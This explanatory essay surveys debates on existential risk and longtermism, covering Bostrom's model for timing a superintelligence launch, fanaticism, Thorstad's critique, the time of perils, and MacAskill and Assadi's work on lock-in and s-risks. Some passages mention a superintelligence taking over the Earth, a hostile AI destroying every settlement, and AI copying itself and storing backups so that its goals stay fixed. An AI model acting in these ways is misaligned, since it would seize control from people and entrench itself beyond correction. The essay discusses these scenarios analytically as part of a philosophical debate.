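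Defenders of neutrality can reply that *A* can't be ranked against *B* or *C*. Broome objects that this kind of neutrality can cancel out real harms. Suppose a policy creates a happy child and makes an existing person somewhat worse off. A neutral change plus a bad one ought to be bad overall, but the combined result may also be impossible to rank against *A*.

If the Asymmetry means that miserable lives count against a future and happy lives count for nothing, it also makes almost any long future bad on balance, because some of the 10¹⁶ people in it would be miserable. Extinction would then be good, apart from its effects on people already alive. A defender could reply that happy lives offset miserable ones without ever giving a reason to create people, but would have to explain why happiness can do the first and not the second.

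Total utilitarianism avoids these problems but implies that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of people with very good lives, which Parfit found hard to accept. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no theory of population can satisfy all of a short list of conditions that most people find plausible. The non-identity problem is a good reason to reject the strict person-affecting view, but a much weaker reason to count every possible person as much as an actual one, since there are many positions in between.

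### Speed as well as safety

The last part of Bostrom's 2003 paper addresses utilitarians who take a person-affecting view. If nobody then alive would live to see space settled, sudden extinction would mean each person lost about 40 years of life, or 240 billion years in total for the world's six billion people. Bostrom considered this loss similar in scale to those from poverty, hunger and disease, and concluded that such a utilitarian should treat existential risk as "very important but not completely dominating". The best cause for each person would depend on where they could do the most good.

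But some people now alive might reach that universe, if technology halted ageing in time. Forecasts about technology have such a poor record that Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance below about 1%. A 1% chance of living for a billion years gives an expected ten million years, which is 250,000 times the 40 years at stake otherwise. This comparison assumes that the billionth year is worth as much as the first. Bostrom admitted that extra money does little for people who already have plenty, but he thought that extra years and greater mental powers might not lose their value in the same way.

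If he is right, speed matters as well as safety. A total utilitarian can accept a delay of ten million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point, because someone will still enjoy the settled universe afterwards. A person-affecting utilitarian wants people now alive to enjoy it, and most of them will be dead within a century. Such a utilitarian therefore has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the near certainty that these people will die of old age.

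### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts numbers on this trade-off. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Launching also has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once:

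- Never launching gives 40 years.
- Launching gives (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years in expectation.
- The two are equal when *x* = 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Launching therefore raises life expectancy unless it is more than 97% likely to kill everyone. Bostrom compares launching to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day. But the 97% threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, which he called somewhat arbitrary in a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

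In practice people could also wait while researchers made the technology safer. Waiting has a cost, because some of those who would have benefited die in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The starting risk affects how long it takes to reach this level, but not the level itself.

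| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The longest waits come when the starting risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. Waiting gains little if safety improves very slowly, and the work is soon done if it improves very fast.

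Discounting later years makes a very long life less attractive. At 3% a year, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about two and a half years, and the break-even risk in the simplest model drops from 97% to 44%. Each extra year may also be worth less than the one before, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. On the curve that Bostrom takes from health economics, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, not 35 times. That alone lowers the break-even risk from 97% to about 93%. If life after superintelligence were also much better than life now, people would have a reason to launch sooner.

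Bostrom's more detailed models allow for the possibility that researchers will learn most about a system's safety once they have the system to study. In these models, it is often best to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. When researchers can test the system during the pause, the best policy is to launch early if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

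These waits are probably too short even on Bostrom's own terms. His constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan, but 170,000 deaths a day amounts to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people are fairly young. At that rate, the eight-month wait becomes roughly ten years.

### What the result leaves out

Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations, and nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives. A badly designed pause could also shift AI development to less careful countries or military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban. In the forum discussion he added that he was not calling a 97% risk acceptable, and that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, though he thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view.

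The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this kind of disclaimer a "deniability clause". He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave the one that includes future generations for later. He also expects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of everyone being killed in return for a thousand-year life. That is a guess, but his objection about consent doesn't depend on it. Unlike a surgical patient, who decides whether to take a personal risk, whoever launched superintelligence would be taking the risk for eight billion people. Häggström would want a solid majority of them to agree first.

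A commenter in the forum discussion tested how much the results change if people care a little about later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, people alive now do best by launching after eight months, which gives them an expected 1,120 years of life. If they accepted 10% less, or about a thousand years, they could wait 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6% instead of 19%. So even mild concern for future people leads to a much more cautious policy.

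Another commenter pointed out that the simplest model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second outcome monstrous, and the first is arguably worse, since it would probably leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom replied that his later models add other considerations, and that killing people at random may differ morally from letting technology advance. Other commenters objected that he ignored fates worse than death, and that he gave no probability that ordinary medical research would extend life without superintelligence. He agreed that such medical progress would justify a longer wait.

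In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) also starts from people alive today. He would accept delaying AI by a year to lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not by a decade to lower it by one. A rough count of deaths supports both judgements. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would lead to at most 62 million deaths and a decade's to 620 million, although Barnett puts the figure for a decade at nearly a billion. Lowering extinction risk by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million lives. On this count, that would justify a delay of about 16 months, compared with ten million years for a total utilitarian.

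Barnett also argues that extinction caused by AI need not waste the future, because the AI systems might build a civilisation and settle the galaxies. Bostrom's definition of humanity is broad enough to allow for this, but such a future would be little comfort if the systems had no experiences or lives not worth living.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Many people are unsure whether possible people count. One response is to weigh moral theories by their probability, as one would weigh uncertain facts. Someone who gives total utilitarianism only a 1% chance of being right would then count 10¹⁶ future lives as 10¹⁴, which is still more than ten thousand times the present population. Possible people would decide this person's priorities even though the person is 99% sure that they don't count. (This assumes that the two theories measure value in the same units, which many philosophers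 doubt.)

The same thing happens with uncertain facts, because expected value sets no limit on how good an outcome can be. A large enough prize will make up for any probability, however small. Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, uses "fanaticism" as a technical term for a way theories can rank gambles, which implies that it is better to give up any finite amount of value for a minute chance of some greater amount.

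In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the problem by imagining a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but less than one chance in 10²¹ of receiving any of them.

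Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory must accept one of three unattractive results:

- A reckless theory recommends every swap, and so gives up a sure thing for almost no chance of a vast gain.
- A timid theory refuses some swap, however much larger the prize is and however little the risk increases.
- A non-transitive theory approves each swap but denies that the last ticket is better than the first.

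In ordinary life people try to avoid both timidity and recklessness. Francis, in *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, calls it unreasonably timid to run out of toilet paper for fear of being hit by a car on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark on the strength of a lottery ticket. Beckstead and Thomas show that no consistent ranking avoids both in every case.

Recklessness also has the strange implication that some lotteries are better than every outcome they could produce. Suppose a lottery yields two lives with a probability of 1/2, four with a probability of 1/4, eight with a probability of 1/8, and so on forever. Its expected value is infinite, even though every possible outcome is a finite number of lives.

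One way to avoid recklessness is to set an upper limit on value. If ten billion happy lives reach 99% of that limit, no future, however large, is worth more than a 1% risk of losing them. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. An upper limit can also make irrelevant facts matter. If past lives count towards it, the value of saving people today depends partly on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt. This is the main idea behind the Egyptology argument for fanaticism, which Wilkinson defends against objections from Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Zachary Goodsell.

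Another way is to ignore very small chances, for example by treating anything below one in a billion as zero. It could then be worth staking everything a person owns on a bet just above that threshold, but nothing on an almost identical bet just below it. The result also depends on how people divide up a danger. The chance of a ten-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth in any given hour is far below one in a billion, but an impact is almost certain over a billion years.

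The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel rejects the demand for a complete theory. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), he argues that people can reasonably set formal decision theory aside when it leads to paradox, since they managed without it for most of history. This is sensible advice about the devil's tickets but less helpful for deciding about existential risk, because he would need to say how large a value has to be before decision theory stops being reliable, and whether 10¹⁶ lives is already too many.

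Some arguments for reducing existential risk depend on fanaticism much more than others. Bostrom's example of reducing the risk by 10⁻²⁰ needs a theory that is reckless or close to it. Shulman and Thornley's programme avoids this because it aims to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by one in a thousand, and people fasten seat belts to guard against smaller chances than that.

Individual donors are a harder case. On the same figures, someone who gives $4,000 to the $400 billion programme lowers the risk by about one in a hundred billion. Whether the gift looks fanatical depends on whether the donor considers it alone or as a share of the whole programme. A vote in a national election also has very little chance of changing the result, but few people think voting is fanatical.

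## What present action can change about the far future

Someone can give future people full moral weight and still doubt that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that if the risk is as high as many researchers believe, humanity probably has little future to save. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi think that the future may well be long, but that people could improve it in ways that have little to do with preventing catastrophe.

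### What one safer century is worth

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, grants total utilitarianism and expected value, so that his argument can persuade people who share Bostrom's ethics. He begins with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human life has the same value *v*, and every century carries the same probability *r* of extinction. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − *r*, two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

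*v* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, which is close to Ord's one in six, the whole future is worth only 4*v*.

Now suppose people can reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f*, but can't affect the risk in later centuries:

- The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*.
- Survival secures this century, worth *v*, and a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together they are worth *v*/*r*.
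- The gain is *f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%, raises the chance of survival by two percentage points. Survival is worth 5*v*, so the gain is 0.1*v*. A one-tenth cut would gain the same amount at any level of risk, because a higher risk gives people more to prevent now but leaves fewer later centuries to protect. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only *v*.

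Cutting the total risk by a tenth would be worth a tenth of a century of human life, which is still an enormous benefit, but few projects could achieve that. If ten billion people live in a century, reducing the risk by a trillionth of its level saves about a hundredth of a life. Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

The model also drastically lowers the value Bostrom calculated for reducing existential risk. On his lowest estimate of future lives, reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth a hundred million lives. If a billion people are alive at any time, as he assumed, and the risk is a constant 20% per century, the same reduction is worth about 50 lives. Bostrom thought a reduction of one percentage point was worth a delay of ten million years, but under these assumptions it is worth a delay of about five years.

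### Attempts to rescue the larger figure

Later centuries might be better than this one, with more people living longer and happier lives. Thorstad works out the value of the same 10% cut if the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, its square or its cube:

| Value of each century | Gain at 20% risk per century | Gain at 0.2% risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
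| Grows in proportion to time | 0.5*v* | 50*v* |
| Grows with the square of time | 4.5*v* | 49,950*v* |
| Grows with the cube of time | 60.5*v* | 75 million *v* |

Growth would be roughly cubic if people settled space in every direction at a fixed speed. Growth makes the cut in risk more valuable in both columns, but far more so when the risk is low. Contrary to what most people would expect, those who think extinction is likely therefore have a weaker case for preventing it than those who think it unlikely.

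Exponential growth is an exception. At 20% risk per century, the expected value of the future becomes infinite if each century is at least 25% better than the last. Thorstad replies that nothing grows like this forever. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries, and happiness need not grow as fast as income.

He also doubts that population will expand to fill the available space and energy, since birth rates have fallen as countries have become richer. In the forum discussion under Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Ryan Greenblatt answers that low fertility is unlikely to last, because groups that have more children will make up a growing share of the population. Some people also want to create vast numbers of digital minds, and few people particularly want to stop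 them.

People today might also make every later century safer. But if the risk starts at 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in all centuries gains only about 0.56*v*, and cutting it by nine tenths gains 45*v*. To gain much more, people would have to bring the risk close to zero and keep it there.

### The time of perils

Many researchers expect risk to fall that far. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations on many planets that discover dangerous powers and either learn to limit their use or perish. He called the dangerous stage the time of perils. Thorstad's result changes greatly if humanity is now in such a stage.

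Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. The later centuries are now worth 0.9999/0.0001 × *v*, or 9,999*v*, so surviving this century is worth 10,000*v*. Raising the chance of survival by two percentage points gains about 200*v*, 2,000 times as much as before.

The gain is much smaller if the danger lasts longer or falls less far. The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, using Thorstad's formula and a risk of 20% per century until the danger passes:

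| Length of the time of perils | Later risk 1% per century | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2*v* | 20*v* | 200*v* |
| 2 centuries | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* |
| 5 centuries | 0.9*v* | 8.3*v* | 82*v* |
| 10 centuries | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 27*v* |
| 20 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.4*v* | 3*v* |

A later risk of 0.01% per century is extremely low, about equal to Ord's estimate for natural risks alone. To reach it, people would have to remove nearly all the danger from technology or protect themselves against nature too. A billion-year future requires a still lower risk. According to a forum review of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, Thorstad points out that the risk would have to average no more than one in a billion per year, and he finds it implausible that anyone could know this so far ahead.

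But the possibility matters even if nobody knows it to be true. Someone who gives the 200*v* scenario a 10% chance, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20%, should value the cut at about 20*v*. Greenblatt replies to Thorstad in a similar way, arguing that enormous future populations aren't vanishingly unlikely. This reasoning seems right if the chance of lasting safety is one in ten or one in a hundred, but if it is one in a billion, the case for reducing risk depends on fanaticism in Wilkinson's sense.

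### Reasons to expect a safer future

The time of perils hypothesis needs an explanation of why the risk would fall. If this century is dangerous because of new technology, and technology keeps advancing, the obvious guess is that later centuries will be even more dangerous.

Sagan's answer was space settlement. Thorstad accepts that an asteroid or supervolcano is very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession, but natural risks make up a tiny part of Ord's one-in-six estimate. A superintelligence that had taken over the Earth would be unlikely to spare a few colonists on Mars, and anyone able to spread an engineered disease worldwide might be able to send it there too. Settlements light-years away would be better protected, but people will not build them for many centuries. Matthew Rendall (2024) criticises Thorstad's treatment of settlement in *Space settlement and the time of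 perils*, but agrees that dealing with one risk at a time won't secure a long future.

A commenter on the review of Becker's book argues that many self-sufficient settlements would be very hard to destroy together. If ten settlements each had an independent 20% chance of perishing in a century, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in ten million, low enough for a billion-year future. But if something such as a hostile AI also had a 1% chance per century of destroying every settlement, the total risk could not fall below 1%. The commenter expects the danger from AI either to come true or to fade within a few centuries. That is plausible, but it would mean that settlement does not remove the largest risk.

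Sagan and Ord also hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad asks how much difference this could make, using greater unity as an example. A country acting alone has reason to consider only its own citizens. If it had 5% of the world's population, joining a united world would multiply the number of people its leaders cared about by 20. For China and India, which each have more than 15%, the factor would be less than seven. Even if the risk fell twentyfold, from 20% to 1%, the 10% cut would be worth only about 2*v*.

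He also doubts that governments could become much more patient than their voters. This objection is weaker, because a 20% risk per century threatens the voters themselves, and they don't need to care about distant descendants to want it reduced. Self-interest would give them less reason to reduce a risk from 0.1% to 0.01%.

Leopold Aschenbrenner offered an economic explanation in 2020. In his model, risk rises with the production of consumer goods and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so it makes sense to move workers and research into safety. Under some conditions, risk rises at first, then falls towards zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years.

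Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but doubts that the model fits the main dangers. Advances in AI and biology drive those risks, not consumption. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a system able to push asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it. The model also assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety, but each country would rather let others pay.

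Advanced AI might provide the protection instead. Carl Shulman has suggested that well-aligned AI could block hostile AI and enforce bans on dangerous weapons for billions of years. *High risk, low reward* sets AI aside, but in Becker's book Thorstad calls the idea that superintelligent systems could prevent nearly every future risk "gag-inducingly counterintuitive" to most outsiders. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argued that accelerating self-improvement was unlikely to take AI far beyond human ability, because ideas get harder to find and physical limits constrain progress. With slower progress, one system would be less likely to gain the dominance needed to police the world.

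AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so that objection is now somewhat weaker. But rapid progress doesn't show that AI would be protective, and it could raise the risk first. Of the four explanations, protective AI seems the most able to reduce risk far enough and soon enough, but it depends on people solving what may be the most dangerous problem of the century.

Thorstad has other objections to longtermism besides this argument. In an October 2025 interview with the podcast Into AI Safety, he said he was writing a book of many overlapping objections, because he distrusts claims to have found a single fatal flaw. He agrees that the future matters, but not that improving it is the most important thing to do now.

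### A safer future that is worse

If AI could enforce a set of rules for billions of years, the choice of rules would matter greatly. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that people who care about the long term should work on choices like this as well as on survival. Such work aims at a trajectory change, an improvement in the future that doesn't come from preventing an existential catastrophe. The improvement must last, or be "sticky", as the EA Forum entry *Past and future trajectory changes* puts it.

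MacAskill and Assadi split the value of any action into two parts. Let *P*₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if nobody acts, and *K*₀ the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The action changes these to *P*₁ and *K*₁. Counting the value of a catastrophe as zero, the action's total value is

(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀).

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe.

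They imagine a time when small terrorist groups could use biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would lower this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero. It would also make the world more authoritarian and less diverse, which would reduce the value of the future by 5% at every later time. If the future would otherwise be worth 100:

- The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = +1.
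- The trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5.

Overall the government makes the future worse by 4, yet under maxipok forming it is still the right choice because it makes survival more likely. On these numbers, the government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5%. This result also depends on the harm lasting. If the government fell a tenth of the way through humanity's future, the loss would be about 0.5, and forming it would be the right choice overall.

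Thorstad's argument doesn't help much in choosing between work on survival and work on improving later centuries. A shorter future reduces the value of survival and the value of a 5% improvement in every later century by the same proportion.

### Whether good futures are nearly all alike

Dichotomy is MacAskill and Assadi's name for the claim that every likely future is either almost worthless or almost as good as possible. If it were true, Maxipok would be a safe guide, because nobody could do much to improve a good future and the only useful thing would be to make one more likely.

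Bostrom defended the concept of existential risk in a 2013 reply to Nick Beckstead. He accepted that the concept is less useful if there is a wide range of plausible futures between very good and very bad. But he pointed out that extinction is all or nothing, and suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations "would over time asymptote to the optimal track." On this view, a society that achieves 1% of what is possible will probably go on to achieve 90%.

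*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares reaching a near-ideal future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The voyage is easier if the ship navigates well or if the island is large. Bostrom's reply relies on good navigation, meaning that people will eventually work out what is valuable and pursue it. MacAskill and Assadi object that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing arguments that could change his mind.

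A defender can answer that selfish wants are fairly easy to satisfy. Someone who owned a galaxy could satisfy them all and still have nearly all of it left, so even a weak wish to do good would determine how most of it was used. But some selfish wants have no limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to own more than everyone else. People might also be mistaken about what is good, and fill their galaxies with temples to their god.

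If the island is large, many different futures are close to ideal. MacAskill and Assadi consider a future in which a hundred billion very happy people are free to live as they like on a restored Earth, with little suffering among animals or machines. They say they wouldn't give this up for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. This suggests that value has an upper limit and that such a world is already near it.

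The limit supports Dichotomy only if it is low enough for most surviving civilisations to get close to it, but high enough that the present world isn't already there. If the universe contains many other beings whose lives count towards the total, humanity can change that total only slightly, and over such a small range value still rises almost in proportion to population.

Dichotomy could also be true if the best use of resources is thousands of times better than the rest, since a future that missed it would be almost worthless by comparison. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sense of brightness or weight grows much more slowly than the stimulus, and there is some evidence that pleasure behaves similarly. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided, which is reasonable because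 we can't infer much from either finding about minds very different from ours.

They also object that different groups might divide space between them, which matters even if the best use of resources is vastly better than the others. If those who put resources to the best use controlled 30% of the galaxies, the future would have about 30% of its possible value, and raising their share to 31% would be a real improvement. A commenter on their forum summary, *Against Maxipok*, replies that with a very large number of groups the differences would average out, so the total would be hard to influence and surviving until the division would matter most. The objection is therefore strongest if only a few groups divide space.

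Another commenter defends a weaker version of Dichotomy. Perhaps most arrangements that could become permanent and have predictable effects would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been. These would count as existential catastrophes, so following maxipok would usually be right. A third commenter points out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values should shape it.

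These replies support maxipok as a rule of thumb, which is all Bostrom claimed it to be, but they don't justify supporting the world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example.

### What could last

Most political changes don't last a thousand years, let alone a billion. In the discussion under Mathers, Philip Trammell summarises Thorstad's three reasons why people can rarely do much for the distant future. The effects of an action often fade quickly, good and bad effects are hard to predict and may cancel out, and people may not know which actions would help. As an example of fading effects, Thorstad notes that the populations of Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to pre-war levels by the mid-1950s.

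Trammell answers that the cities might still be permanently ten years behind where they would have been. He adds that donors can always pay for asteroid monitoring, whose long-term benefit is relatively easy to estimate. Another commenter doubts that this is enough to defend longtermism in practice. Asteroid monitoring may already have enough money, and if AI soon becomes very dangerous or very protective, better monitoring may matter for only a few decades.

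MacAskill and Assadi think this century could be unusual because of lock-in, when civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, and describe two ways it could happen.

In one scenario, people give advanced AI the job of enforcing a constitution. Human officials die and their successors may disagree with them, but an AI could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and check its goals against the original. In another, groups divide up space and then can't take territory from one another, because star systems are so far apart that defenders have a large advantage. The first settlers' values might then last as long as their stars.

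Shorter-lived events could matter by determining who is in charge when this happens. A dictator who expected to rule for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and have advanced AI before those twenty years ended.

The argument for lock-in by AI is plausible but depends on systems that nobody has built. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* points out that an AI with fixed goals would still learn new facts, and might come to understand the concepts in its constitution differently. Over billions of years, even a small chance of change per century would probably end the lock-in.

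MacAskill and Assadi suggest delaying permanent decisions where possible, for example by making treaties on space or digital minds expire unless governments renew them. They also suggest temporarily banning claims to territory in space and preventing any one country or company from controlling advanced AI. *Better Futures*, a series of essays by MacAskill published by Forethought, lists similar proposals in its contents, along with slowing the "intelligence explosion".

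They don't estimate how much good their proposals would do. One commenter complains that they show maxipok can miss better options but give little guidance on finding them. Most of the proposals are useful even without an estimate, because they keep decisions open. Several would also reduce the risk of a permanent dictatorship, which maxipok already counts as a catastrophe.

### Whether survival could make things worse

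People with suffering-focused views think preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. For them, humanity's survival is also dangerous, because a civilisation that spreads through space could contain far more suffering than the Earth ever has. Its rulers might keep others in permanent servitude, or create digital minds that suffer and can't escape. Researchers call the possibility of suffering on this scale an s-risk.

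Some of these futures are existential catastrophes on Bostrom's definition, but maxipok does not distinguish them from painless extinction. Neither does MacAskill and Assadi's formula, which gives every catastrophe a value of zero. Suppose instead that survival brings a 95% chance of a future worth +1 and a 5% chance of one worth −20. The expected value of survival is then 0.95 − 1, or −0.05, which is slightly worse than extinction at zero.

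This problem also arises for people who don't hold a suffering-focused view. MacAskill and Assadi describe an "infernotopia", in which people use all the solar system's resources to support beings in lifelong agony. An infernotopia ten times larger seems about ten times worse, even if a utopia ten times larger wouldn't be ten times better. Someone who believes that goodness has a low upper limit but badness has no limit may therefore have to conclude that survival is bad on balance.

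One estimate is that people could reach about 10²² star systems. If the value of a single happy solar system is close to the upper limit on value, even a one in 10²² chance that all of those systems become infernotopias, places full of suffering, would outweigh it. This is fanaticism again, but with a minute chance of vast suffering instead of vast happiness. People who distrust the calculation about happiness should distrust this one too.

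A commenter thinks such futures very unlikely, because beings who found life unbearable could end it. The commenter makes an exception for suffering that someone deliberately creates as a threat. But this reasoning depends on those who suffer being able to end their lives. Farm animals can't choose to die, and the owner of a digital mind might be able to restart it whenever it stopped.

People who take these dangers seriously can still oppose extinction, since good futures may be much more likely than terrible ones. But they have a reason to put more effort into influencing what becomes permanent, especially legal protection for digital minds and limits on what any ruler can do to them.
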